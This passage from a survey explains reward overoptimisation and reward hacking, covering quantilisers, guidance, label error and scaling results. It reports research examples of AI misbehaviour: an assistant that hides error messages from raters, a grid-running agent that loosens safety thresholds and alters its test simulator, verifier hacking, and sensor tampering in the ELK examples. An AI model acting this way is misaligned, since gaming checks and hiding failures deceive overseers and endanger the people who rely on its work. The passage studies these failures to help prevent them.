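If one output straddles the threshold, it gets the remaining probability. With $q = 1$ the quantiliser reproduces the trusted distribution, and as $q$ approaches zero it becomes a maximiser.

Now let $h(y)$ be the harm that an output does beyond what its score reflects, and suppose that $h$ is never negative. No output becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before, so

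$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[h] \;=\; \sum_y Q(y)\,h(y) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,h(y) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[h]$$

According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, choosing from the top 10% causes at most ten times as much harm on average as relying on the trusted distribution, and choosing from the top 1% causes at most a hundred times as much. The bound requires no assumption about how harm is related to the score. It holds even if every harmful output ranks at the top, and even for heavy-tailed errors, where a KL penalty can fail, as long as the average harm under $\pi_0$ is finite.

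With Gans's three outputs and $q = 0.5$, the top half consists of all of C, the rare and overrated output, and nearly all of A, so the quantiliser picks C 4% of the time and A 96%.

| $q$ | Share of C | Learned score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.621 | 0.880 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.624 | 0.800 |
| 0.05 | 40% | 0.628 | 0.700 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

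With the best choice of $q$, the quantiliser does better here than best-of-n (0.844) or the KL-penalised policy (about 0.86). But the learned score keeps rising as $q$ falls, so it can't be used to decide where to stop. *Embedded Agency* describes the setting as a knob that seems to improve performance while increasing the risk, until the system fails, possibly all at once.

Best-of-n has a similar bound, with n in place of $1/q$, but a quantiliser scores higher on average under the same bound. Choosing at random from the top 10% gives an output at the 95th percentile on average, while best-of-10 averages the 91st. Ryan Carey explains in *when to use quantilization* that no other method gets a higher average score under a given limit on the density ratio.

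### When the guarantee fails

The condition that $h$ is never negative is important. It means an action can be worse than its score suggests but never better. Suppose instead that half of people's ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 10 points and half have a hidden cost of 10. These hidden effects average zero, so the trusted distribution looks harmless. But if the costly actions score higher, a quantiliser with $q = 0.5$ will choose only those.

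Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that quantilisers still have a guarantee if hidden benefits have an upper limit, although it weakens as the limit rises. If hidden costs are limited but benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or plain maximisation, never from anything in between. If neither is limited, only imitation has a guarantee.

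Carey also tried the method on three simulated tasks, each with a flawed score. A car between two hills got points for being far to the right, when the aim was to finish quickly. A hopping robot got points for leaning forward, when the aim was to stay up and travel far. In a pinball game, the designer didn't want the player to trap the ball bouncing between two bumpers, but the score didn't account for this. Carey trained the quantilisers to copy the highest-scoring human attempts, and compared them with systems that copied all the attempts and with reinforcement learning on the flawed score.

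Reinforcement learning exploited the flaw in all three tasks, and the quantilisers did better than it every time. The quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ also clearly beat simple imitation on the hopping robot, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. Pinball was the only task with a theoretical guarantee, and its results showed no clear trend, possibly because Carey had only 380 recorded games, and the top 1% of those is about four games.

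The harm bound also covers only a single choice. If the trusted distribution leads to disaster once in a million decisions, a quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ may do so once in 10,000. Over 10,000 independent decisions, the chance of at least one disaster could then be 63%, compared with 1% for imitation. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. The reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantiliser as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

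Someone also has to supply the trusted distribution. If very few of the actions in it are dangerous, one picked at random is very likely safe, but *Embedded Agency* asks where such a distribution would come from. Turner raised the same doubt when considering quantilisers as a fix for graders. MIRI suggests weighting actions by how likely a person is to take them. In practice this could mean asking a language model to write as a good and capable person would, an idea that *Quantilizers and Generative Models* examines in detail. The model might then imitate someone who wrongly believes they are good. As $q$ shrinks, the selected text comes from increasingly strange imagined authors, one of which might be a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist.

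Strong selection also requires many samples. Each halving of $q$ doubles the number needed, so finding an answer that the model would give once in a billion attempts takes about a billion attempts. At that level of selection, the guarantee allows a billion times the ordinary harm. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that a quantiliser is more dangerous than the model it samples from to the same extent that it is more powerful.

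One commenter replied that this is the wrong comparison, because quantilisers are meant to be safer than systems without an underlying generative model, on tasks that need little filtering. Developers could also save some computation by training a second model on the filtered outputs. Another commenter suggested feeding good outputs back into the generator so that its typical output gradually improves. This makes better outputs easier to reach, but keeping the top 10% six times in a row can increase harm by up to a millionfold, the same limit as keeping the top millionth once. The exchange ended with the worry that a continuous path might lead from a typical person to a very dangerous model.

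### Steering a generator with a score

Image generators offer a less drastic way to combine a score with a model of what is normal. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at a time until a realistic image is left. Guidance adds a small push towards a higher score at each step. *ReGuide* (2026) describes how developers have used guidance to steer images towards a given subject, a caption or a pleasing style without retraining the model. The defender of the face analogy had roughly this in mind for planning.

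Planning researchers had already met this problem. In *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, Janner, Du and colleagues (2022) observe that when a powerful optimiser plans with a learned model of the world, the result often looks more like an adversarial example than a good plan. Many researchers had therefore used deliberately weak optimisers, such as ones that try random action sequences and keep the best. Janner and colleagues instead trained a diffusion model on whole sequences of states and actions, along with a second network that predicts a sequence's total reward. Their system, Diffuser, starts with a noisy plan and removes the noise step by step while steering the plan towards higher predicted reward. It then carries out the first action and plans again.

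Ideally, guidance draws samples from

$$\tilde p(x) \;\propto\; p(x)\, e^{\omega\, r(x)}$$

where $p$ is the generator's own distribution, $r$ is the score and $\omega$ is the guidance scale. This is the formula for the KL-penalised policy again, with $\omega$ in place of $1/\lambda$, so turning up the guidance is equivalent to lowering the penalty.

In the earlier example of answer length, guidance by the original reward model moves the average length to $2\omega$, so quality peaks at $\omega = 0.5$ and is back where it started by $\omega = 1$. The generator pulls towards ordinary lengths with a fixed strength, so a large enough $\omega$ overcomes it.

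In practice, guidance has a further problem, because each push depends on an estimate of what a half-finished, noisy plan might turn into. Lee and Choi (2025), in *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*, point out that the usual networks predict the average return of the finished plan, but the formula requires the logarithm of the average of the return's exponential. If a noisy plan is equally likely to end up with a return of 0 or 10, the network predicts 5, while the correct value is 9.3. Lee and Choi prove that for some noisy plans the resulting error in the push grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of dimensions. The problem is therefore worst for long, detailed plans, and the pushes can move them so far from the data that they become physically impossible.

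Their remedy is to find the plans in the data most similar to the half-finished plan and, after each guidance step, move the sample back into the space those neighbours span. This changes the sampling but leaves the objective as it was. Even with a perfect score, inaccurate guidance steps can produce impossible plans, so a strange plan at high guidance doesn't prove that the score was wrong.

Some planners use best-of-n: they generate many candidate plans without steering them towards higher estimated value, then keep the one that scores highest. *Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that with too many candidates, this method also selects plans whose value is overestimated. It proposes learning which starting noise leads to good plans, with a penalty for moving far from the data.

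### What staying typical costs

All these methods stay safe by keeping close to what the generator would have produced anyway, and the main objection to them is that the best outputs may be somewhere else. Even a flawless score wouldn't get around this. Suppose that true quality is normally distributed under the trusted distribution and that the quantiliser can measure it exactly:

| $q$ | Average quality (standard deviations above the mean) | Limit on harm, relative to the trusted distribution |
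|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 10 times |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 100 times |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1,000 times |
| 0.000001 | 4.95 | 1,000,000 times |

Each extra standard deviation takes more draws to reach than the last. An output ten standard deviations above the mean would turn up less than once in $10^{23}$ draws, so for practical purposes no quantiliser will produce one. If a cure for a disease is that far from what people ordinarily write, quantilising rules it out along with the disasters.

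Ackermann and colleagues' test of a moving anchor for the KL penalty gives some idea of how much restraint can lower performance in ordinary training. Loosening the restraint in this way gained almost eight points in a single run, even with the old reward model. A fixed anchor is only one form of restraint, but the result suggests that developers can restrain optimisation too much as well as too little.

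Restrained methods may be enough for many tasks. If the tenth-best attempt in a hundred is good enough, any attempt from the top 10% will do. It is less clear whether a generator can produce something new by combining familiar parts. Janner and colleagues trained Diffuser only on straight paths, and it joined pieces of them into V-shaped paths it had never seen. But *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (2025) reports that pretrained diffusion planners tend to produce plans that resemble past data rather than new combinations, and that gradient guidance often gets stuck in a local optimum among familiar plans.

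It also matters whether actions or their results have to be typical. *ReGuide* describes a shift from asking whether an action looks like an expert's to asking whether it leads to a situation an expert might have reached. This allows unusual actions with familiar results, which should suit a robot that has to recover from a slip, but it doesn't help when the goal is a result no expert has achieved.

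A quantiliser is much less restrictive when applied to each small step instead of to whole plans. If the generator would choose each step of a twenty-step plan one time in ten, the whole plan has a probability of $10^{-20}$, so a quantiliser that ranks whole plans will practically never select it. One that picks from the top 10% at each step could easily select it. But its limit on harm also loosens tenfold at each step, so after twenty steps it allows up to $10^{20}$ times the harm of the trusted distribution.

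## The view that the objective is wrong, however robustly it is learned

Fresh labels and adversarial training are meant to make a learned objective agree more closely with human judgements. A published reply to Grace's essay argued that this isn't enough, because the judgements can be wrong too. Even a model that perfectly predicted people's answers to every comparison would be unsafe to optimise.

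The reply granted that errors which are small everywhere do little harm, and that most differences between people's values are probably small in this way. The problem it described was large errors about a few bad situations that people can't tell from good ones.

The reply's main example comes from a report by ARC, a research organisation that works on AI alignment. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond, and people rate its plans by what the cameras will show. One plan keeps the diamond safe. Another lets a thief take it and feeds the cameras a false picture. The footage is identical, so both plans get the top rating, although everyone involved would reject the second if they knew about the tampering. The system's predictions may well take the tampering into account. Training it to report such facts is an open problem, according to *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a reference page on the subject.

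### Label error and model error

Write $h(y)$ for the average rating that the labellers would give an output $y$ under the conditions in which they work. The error in the learned score then has two parts:

$$r(y) - r^*(y) \;=\; \underbrace{r(y) - h(y)}_{\text{model error}} \;+\; \underbrace{h(y) - r^*(y)}_{\text{label error}}$$

More data of the same kind brings $r$ closer to $h$ but does not reduce the label error. If the model error is tiny everywhere, maximising the score loses very little *rated* quality, but there is no limit on how much true quality it can lose.

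Adversarial training has the same problem. It searches for outputs that the model and the labellers rate differently, and adds them to the training data with the labellers' ratings. The model and the labellers both rate the tampered footage highly, so the search doesn't pick it out. If the model had happened to learn to give tampered footage a low score, adversarial training would treat that score as a mistake and raise it.

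Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalise this view in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, raters see only part of what happens, form a belief about the rest, and compare outcomes by their expected value under that belief. With unlimited comparisons and deterministic observations, standard training selects the policy that looks best to these raters.

One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. To illustrate, a successful installation could be worth 6 points, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0, with installation succeeding half the time. A rater who finds nothing in the log has to guess whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried.

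| Plan | True value | Apparent value if the rater suspects hiding 10% of the time | Apparent value at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't install | 0 | −0.6 | −5.4 |
| Install, errors visible | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install, errors hidden | 0 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

A trusting rater teaches the assistant to hide its errors. The best plan ranks first only if the rater's suspicion exceeds about 83%. In Lang and colleagues' simulation of their version, the policy switched from hiding to open installation exactly where the theory predicted.

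Too much suspicion also causes problems. In another example, the assistant produces long logs that nobody wants, because a sceptical rater would otherwise assume it had done nothing. Lang and colleagues prove that when training on such ratings leads to a worse policy than training on the true objective would, the policy must either make people overestimate it more or sacrifice real performance to stop them underestimating it.

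Developers may be able to correct for what raters can't see by taking the raters' beliefs into account. In four simulated cases where standard training failed, training that used the rater's exact beliefs found the best policy in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck, since the feedback was also compatible with other objectives. Even unlimited data would leave some ambiguity, because a successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so the ratings reveal only an average of the two values.

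### How good does a proxy have to be?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set a very high standard. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average reward that a policy $\pi$ earns. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies that it ranks the wrong way round:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

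If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and no increase in the proxy can ever reduce true reward.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 point to the robot's owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and bedroom is unhackable if the robot makes a fixed choice about whether to clean each room, since the kitchen, which the proxy leaves out, is worth no more than either room the proxy counts.

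This no longer holds if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, which earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten, which earns a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9. The first policy has the higher proxy reward but the lower true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. If the available policies include an open set, which roughly means that their probabilities can vary slightly in every direction, then two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them is constant. This is because average reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. Unless two non-constant linear functions rise in the same direction, some change raises one and lowers the other. The result still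 holds if we consider only policies that nearly maximise the proxy, because those also include an open set. With a finite list of policies, however, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

The theorem is less alarming than it sounds because it defines hackability broadly. A proxy that is wrong in the sixth decimal place counts as hackable, even though maximising it would lose almost no true reward. The definition also covers cases that training is unlikely to reach, and Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking. They still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and that developers should use them to train policies in a controlled setting and validate the results before deployment.

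A more informative question is when maximising a proxy leaves people worse off than before. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth discusses a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which every good thing uses limited resources. Suppose people care equally about happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, which are limited by $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, but can measure only happiness. Maximising happiness drives beauty to zero and gives a total of about 4.25. This leaves a society that started with 3 of each worse off, but one that started with 2 of each slightly better off.

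In this model, maximising the proxy always reduces every good the proxy omits to its minimum. The result is worse than the status quo if people currently have some of an omitted good and nothing else could make up for losing it. Neth suggests stopping when things start to get worse and then looking for a better proxy. This is sensible for many public policies, but it requires someone to notice the decline, which sensor tampering prevents.

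### When ignorance is safer than competence

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a fixed objective has to contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. They compare such an agent with an uninformed policy, which reflects no knowledge of the world or of what people want. An untrained robot, for example, just falls over, which is useless but harmless, while a superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary score might rearrange the whole world to increase that score. They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold set between the performance levels of these two robots.

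In the simplest version, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and the agent can bring about only a few of them. It goes down the proxy's ranking until it reaches one that it can achieve. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcome that will be, so the ranking has to be good a long way down. The information that the proxy carries about the true objective must be at least

$$I(r^*; r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(v)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(p_{\text{safe}})\big)$$

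Here $p_{\text{att}}$ is the chance that the agent can achieve a given outcome, $p_{\text{safe}}$ is the share of outcomes that are safe, and $v$ is the probability of a safe result that the designer requires. $\mathrm{Bern}(v)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $v$. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, one in a million is achievable and $v = 0.5$, the KL term is about 4 bits and the total is about 4 million bits. If only one outcome in a billion is achievable, the total rises to about 4 billion bits. A comparison between two outputs supplies at most one bit.

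The bound assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning one reveals nothing about the others. Reward models are useful because this is false. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which similar outcomes are grouped into clusters and each cluster has a single value, independent of the others. They think generalisation is unlikely to solve the problem in practice. But they assume that each policy has one certain outcome and that all outcomes in a cluster are equally achievable. Reaching a cluster is then no easier than reaching a particular outcome in it, so the bound stays as large as before. If an agent that can't achieve one outcome can often achieve a similar one instead, the bound is smaller.

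Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that runs a power grid and is scored on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer who thought of this plan could rule it out, but they worry that there are too many such plans to list.

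Limited capability can help. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any amount of information, however small, there is some proxy and some strength of KL penalty with which the agent does better than the best uninformed policy. The proof assumes that some equally promising uninformed policies differ in how well they actually perform. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't tell a developer how strong the penalty should be. They also suggest updating the objective as the agent acts, but their theorems cover only a fixed objective.

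### A grader that was never fitted to anything

A verifier, a program that checks answers, has no model error because its verdict is the label. It can still accept wrong answers, such as code that passes the available tests but fails on other inputs. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies what happens when developers train a language model on a verifier's verdicts.

They argue that the training record can't show whether some accepted answers are wrong. If the verifier gives the same rewards in a world where every accepted answer is correct and in one where some are wrong, the prompts, answers, rewards and gradients follow the same distribution in both. Any alarm based on them therefore goes off equally often in both. Even someone who knows that some accepted answers are wrong can't be sure to identify them, and no adjustment based on the record alone is certain to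 reduce wrong answers without also reducing correct ones.

These limits apply to a monitor that has no information about correctness beyond the verdicts. A person who reads the answers and understands the task has more, and an experiment by Moya and colleagues shows how much that helps. They trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace digits in a sequence according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which those two were right and the earlier ones were wrong. Before reinforcement learning, they deliberately taught the model a mixture of correct, hacked and rejected answers.

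After 20 rounds of ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Moya and colleagues then repeated the training with audits that revealed whether accepted answers were correct, and used the results to lower the probability of wrong answers. Correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter. The verifier was as flawed as before, so the improvement came from better labels.

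### Good labels that teach the wrong lesson

Labels can also mislead when each one is reasonable. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a language model to give two kinds of answer to prompts containing the phrase "can you". It mentioned "AI" only in its good answers, whether or not the term was relevant. GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the resulting pairs, only the preferred answer contained "AI", and in 0.12% only the rejected answer did. Human annotators showed the same pattern.

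A reward model trained on these pairs learned to reward the keyword. Reinforcement learning raised the share of answers containing it from 19% to 100%, and best-of-16 raised it from 20% to 60%. GPT-4.1 also rated the answers as better. With similarly trained reward models, best-of-n amplified brand promotion, sexist claims and expressions of self-preservation.

Given two answers with similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the keyword "AI" in 79.4% of cases, while the reward model preferred the one with it in 76.9%. The reward model's preference is therefore model error, even though more pairs from the same source would only have reinforced it. The training data lacked pairs of equally good answers that differed in the keyword.

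The policy's answers also contributed to the bias. Four independent reward models gave lower scores to answers with the keyword in matched pairs, but still selected more answers containing it as n grew, because the policy rarely produced a good answer without it. When Hahm and colleagues made answers with and without the keyword about equally good, the bias didn't grow. They had engineered the link between bias and quality, and whether ordinary training produces such links is an open question. A small share of biased data may be enough, since best-of-n amplified the bias about as much when 5% of an otherwise normal dataset had the biased pattern as it did with the original data.

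### Would the labeller have objected?

The main objection to this view is that many failures in practice are obvious. A person doesn't need better sensors to see that an answer is gibberish or full of pointless emojis. Anyone asked to label these outputs would have marked them as bad, so the fault is in the model, and making it more robust is the right response. In the discussion that followed the reply to Grace, a co-author made a similar point about scarce data, arguing that developers can often see that a system hasn't learned what they want and hold back its release.

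This seems right about most of the failures people have described. But people describe the failures they notice, and they are least likely to notice label errors, so a list of known examples can't show that label errors are rare.

A simple test for a particular failure is to show the output to the original labeller under the original conditions. If the labeller rates it lower than the learned score implied, the model mispredicted the labeller's rating. If the rating stays high but drops once the labeller has more time or information, the label was wrong.

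| Failing output | Original labeller, asked again | Better-informed judge | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with an irrelevant "AI" | Prefers a matched answer without it in 79% of pairs | Not needed | Model |
| Sequence with wrong early digits | Accepts it | Rejects it | Label |
| Failed installation with a hidden error | Still rates it too highly | Marks it down | Label |

For a fair comparison, the answer without the keyword has to be good too. Against a poor one, the answer with "AI" would have won again, and the reward model would have wrongly passed the test. Testing a single pair isn't enough either, because GPT-4.1 failed to prefer the cleaner answer about one time in five.

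The test also requires someone to know that the output is a failure. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes an AI system that secretly builds many tiny machines, which replace the objects in a room with fakes. If someone breaks a fake egg, the machines imitate the sound of a real egg breaking. If the machines were good enough, almost any experiment would give the expected result, so a labeller with every possible sensor would still approve.

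## What happens to true quality as optimisation increases

An experimenter can get around undetectable failures by defining true quality in advance. Gao and colleagues did this in a 2022 study, which many later measurements build on, to find out how far a policy can raise its learned score before its answers get worse. Measuring this with people would have taken a huge number of labels, so they used a large reward model instead.

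### A reward model in place of people

This gold reward model has 6 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They kept 10% of the pairs for validation and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. Then they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each of these smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

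The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the learned score kept rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Two short formulas fit the average gain in gold score, one for each method of optimisation:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score | $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ | $d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$ |
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $\alpha / 2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
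| Gain at the peak | $\alpha^2 / 4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | $\alpha / \beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon losses offset the gains. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peaks.

With best-of-n, the gain in quality has disappeared by twice the distance at which quality peaks, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. If quality peaks at n = 19, which is 2 nats, the formula predicts that it returns to its starting level at 8 nats, which takes about 8,100 draws. With reinforcement learning, quality declines more gently, and the gain lasts until about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where it implies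 an infinitely steep improvement.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the curve continued as the formula predicted. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the decline came later and quality peaked higher.

### Equal distances, unequal damage

Independent Gaussian noise would slow the improvement without reversing it, so the fall in true quality needs another explanation. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to the reward model failing on unfamiliar outputs, an effect they associate with $\beta$. They attribute the part of the shortfall captured by $\alpha$ to noise. In an online discussion of the results, one reader doubted that the effects separate so neatly. The paper's first author, leogao, thought that simple noise can be separated out but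 agreed that the rest is a bit blurry.

Best-of-n stays near the starting policy, and its KL divergence grows roughly as the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, each step starts from the policy the previous step produced, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Reinforcement learning therefore needs far more KL divergence to reach the same improvement or the same decline. When gold score is plotted against learned score instead, the two methods look much more alike, although reinforcement learning peaks somewhat higher.

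This is a difficulty for the simplest version of the distribution-shift view, in which the danger depends on how far the policy has moved. A policy can change in many ways that add to the KL divergence but affect neither score, and a small, well-aimed change can do a lot of harm. In the earlier example with one flawed output in a thousand, the policy also moved equally far whether or not the flaw became common.

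Even the gain in learned score doesn't depend on KL divergence alone. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that for the KL-penalised policy this gain equals $\lambda$ times the Jeffreys divergence, which is the sum of the KL divergences between the old and new policies in both directions. A gain proportional to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ is only an upper limit.

Gao and colleagues also varied the strength of the KL penalty. At a given KL divergence, a policy trained with a penalty had a higher learned score than one trained without it, but the same gold score, so the extra learned score was all error. In this experiment, the penalty did no more for true quality than stopping training early would have. Gao and colleagues trust this result less than their others because they saw signs that it depends on the training settings.

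### Larger policies and better reward models

Gao and colleagues compared their usual policy with a larger one of 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with better answers and had less to gain, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its learned and gold scores was nearly the same. If exploiting a reward model takes skill, the larger policy should have done it sooner, though they tested only these two sizes.

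Newer results on policy size are mixed. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a weak judge model checked medical answers against a list of criteria, and a panel of other judges rechecked its decisions. The share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected grew at a comparable rate for policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained policies with judges that reason in writing before they give a verdict. The policy with 8 billion parameters reached the highest peak but began to decline around step 130, while one with 4 billion peaked around step 320 and the smallest two peaked near the end of the run. These peaks are measured in training steps, whereas Gao and colleagues compared peaks by KL divergence. Both results could be right if the largest policy moved further from its starting point with each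 step.

The reward model's quality has a clearer effect. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust, whatever their size or amount of data. They compared validation loss with the gold score at n = 1,000 and found weak evidence for this. If it were generally true, validation loss would be a good guide to how reliable a reward model is under optimisation.

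But these reward models shared an architecture and a labeller, and the validation pairs came from the same source as the training pairs. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) tested how well accuracy predicts which reward model will train the better language model. Accuracy on prompts from the training set was a much better predictor than accuracy on RewardBench2, a standard benchmark, where the correlation was negative.

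More data also helps if it is new. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models in the 2022 study did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't raise the gold score, while training on 8,000 different comparisons raised it substantially.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much more a policy can improve when its reward model is trained on more data. They used a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons, and applied best-of-n up to n = 8,192. The peak gain in gold score rose slowly, in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Multiplying the data by 500, the full width of their range, raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 40%. For the smallest model, $\ln M$ fitted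 almost equally well, so slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

Their theory also suggests that the worthwhile KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data justifies optimising about 2.3 nats further. In the theory, the qualities of different answers are independent and normally distributed. Aouad and colleagues found that the gold scores for individual prompts could be visibly skewed, but the pattern in the peaks still held, including when noise reversed about a third of the labels.

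### When the gold model is wrong too

A gold reward model can also be wrong, and if it shares an error with the models trained to imitate it, optimisation can exploit that error and the experiment will record an improvement. Shared errors are quite likely when the gold model and those models have the same architecture, as they did in 2022, and those models are trained on the gold model's judgements.

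One of the study's sample questions illustrates the problem by accident. It asks, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of ten answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of a hundred described a tornado, which raised the learned score from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold score to −0.34. So far this is ordinary overoptimisation. But the best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and the gold model gave it 0.55, more than it gave the sponge. Most people would surely prefer the sponge. (Individual questions don't follow the smooth curve, which appears only in averages over many of them.)

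leogao distinguishes three gaps in this kind of training. The reward model becomes less valid on new kinds of output, it doesn't capture its data perfectly, and the data may not reflect what people want. The experiment covers the first two. It can't say anything about the third, because the labels are correct by definition, and leogao thought this gap plausibly contains most of the difficulty of specifying a good objective. The measured curves therefore have little to say about the view that the labels themselves are wrong.

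### Training without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two similar methods on summaries of Reddit posts. They used Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven strengths of KL constraint, and GPT-4 judged how often the models' summaries beat those in the dataset.

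Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. With loose constraints, the policy often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The 2022 reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, which has the same shape as the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula, so the data don't favour either.

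In these methods, the policy itself is the scorer. An answer's implicit score is $\lambda \ln(\pi/\pi_0)$, which measures how much more likely training has made it. Comparisons constrain this score only for the answers they include. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a prompt with three possible answers and two comparisons, which rank the first two answers in opposite orders. The best fit makes these two answers equally likely. A policy that gives each of them half the probability fits the data, but so does one that puts practically all of it on the third answer, which nobody has judged. In a small simulated task, all three methods moved probability to sequences outside the data.

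The third answer becomes likely because the data don't constrain its probability, which is a problem of coverage. It is hard to call this adversarial exploitation, because these methods don't generate new answers during training and select the highest-scoring ones.

The smallest model got worse almost immediately and relied more on simple features such as length. This needn't conflict with the earlier finding about policy size, because a smaller policy in these methods is also a smaller scorer. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relation between how accurately the implicit score ranked comparisons and how good the summaries were, so this accuracy did not help to choose between policies.

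### A decline with no learning error

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) gave agents in small simulated worlds a proxy reward that differed from the true reward by a known amount. The proxy was not learned from data, so it had no unfamiliar inputs to fail on. In 19.3% of 30,400 experiments, true reward still rose and then fell as optimisation increased.

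Their explanation is geometric. Like Skalse and colleagues' theorem, it starts from the fact that average reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each situation. The possible combinations of these frequencies form a solid with flat faces. An optimiser moves in whichever direction raises the proxy fastest. Inside the solid, this also raises true reward if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. When the optimiser reaches a face, it has to turn and move along that face, and the new direction may lower true reward. It may then meet more faces, and each new turn could also lower true reward.

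Suppose a cleaning robot has 10 units of energy a day, and a window takes 2 units to clean while a floor takes 1. Its owner values each clean window or floor at 1, but the proxy counts only windows. The robot begins by cleaning four floors and no windows, which is worth 4 to the owner. It then uses its 6 spare units to clean three windows, and the total rises to 7. After that, each extra window means giving up two floors. The robot ends up cleaning five windows and no floors, which is worth 5.

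The proxy makes the same mistake throughout, since it always gives floors a value of zero. Quality falls because the robot runs out of ways to clean more windows without sacrificing something else. Seeing true quality rise and then fall is therefore not enough to show whether a scorer fails on unfamiliar outputs or the objective was always wrong.

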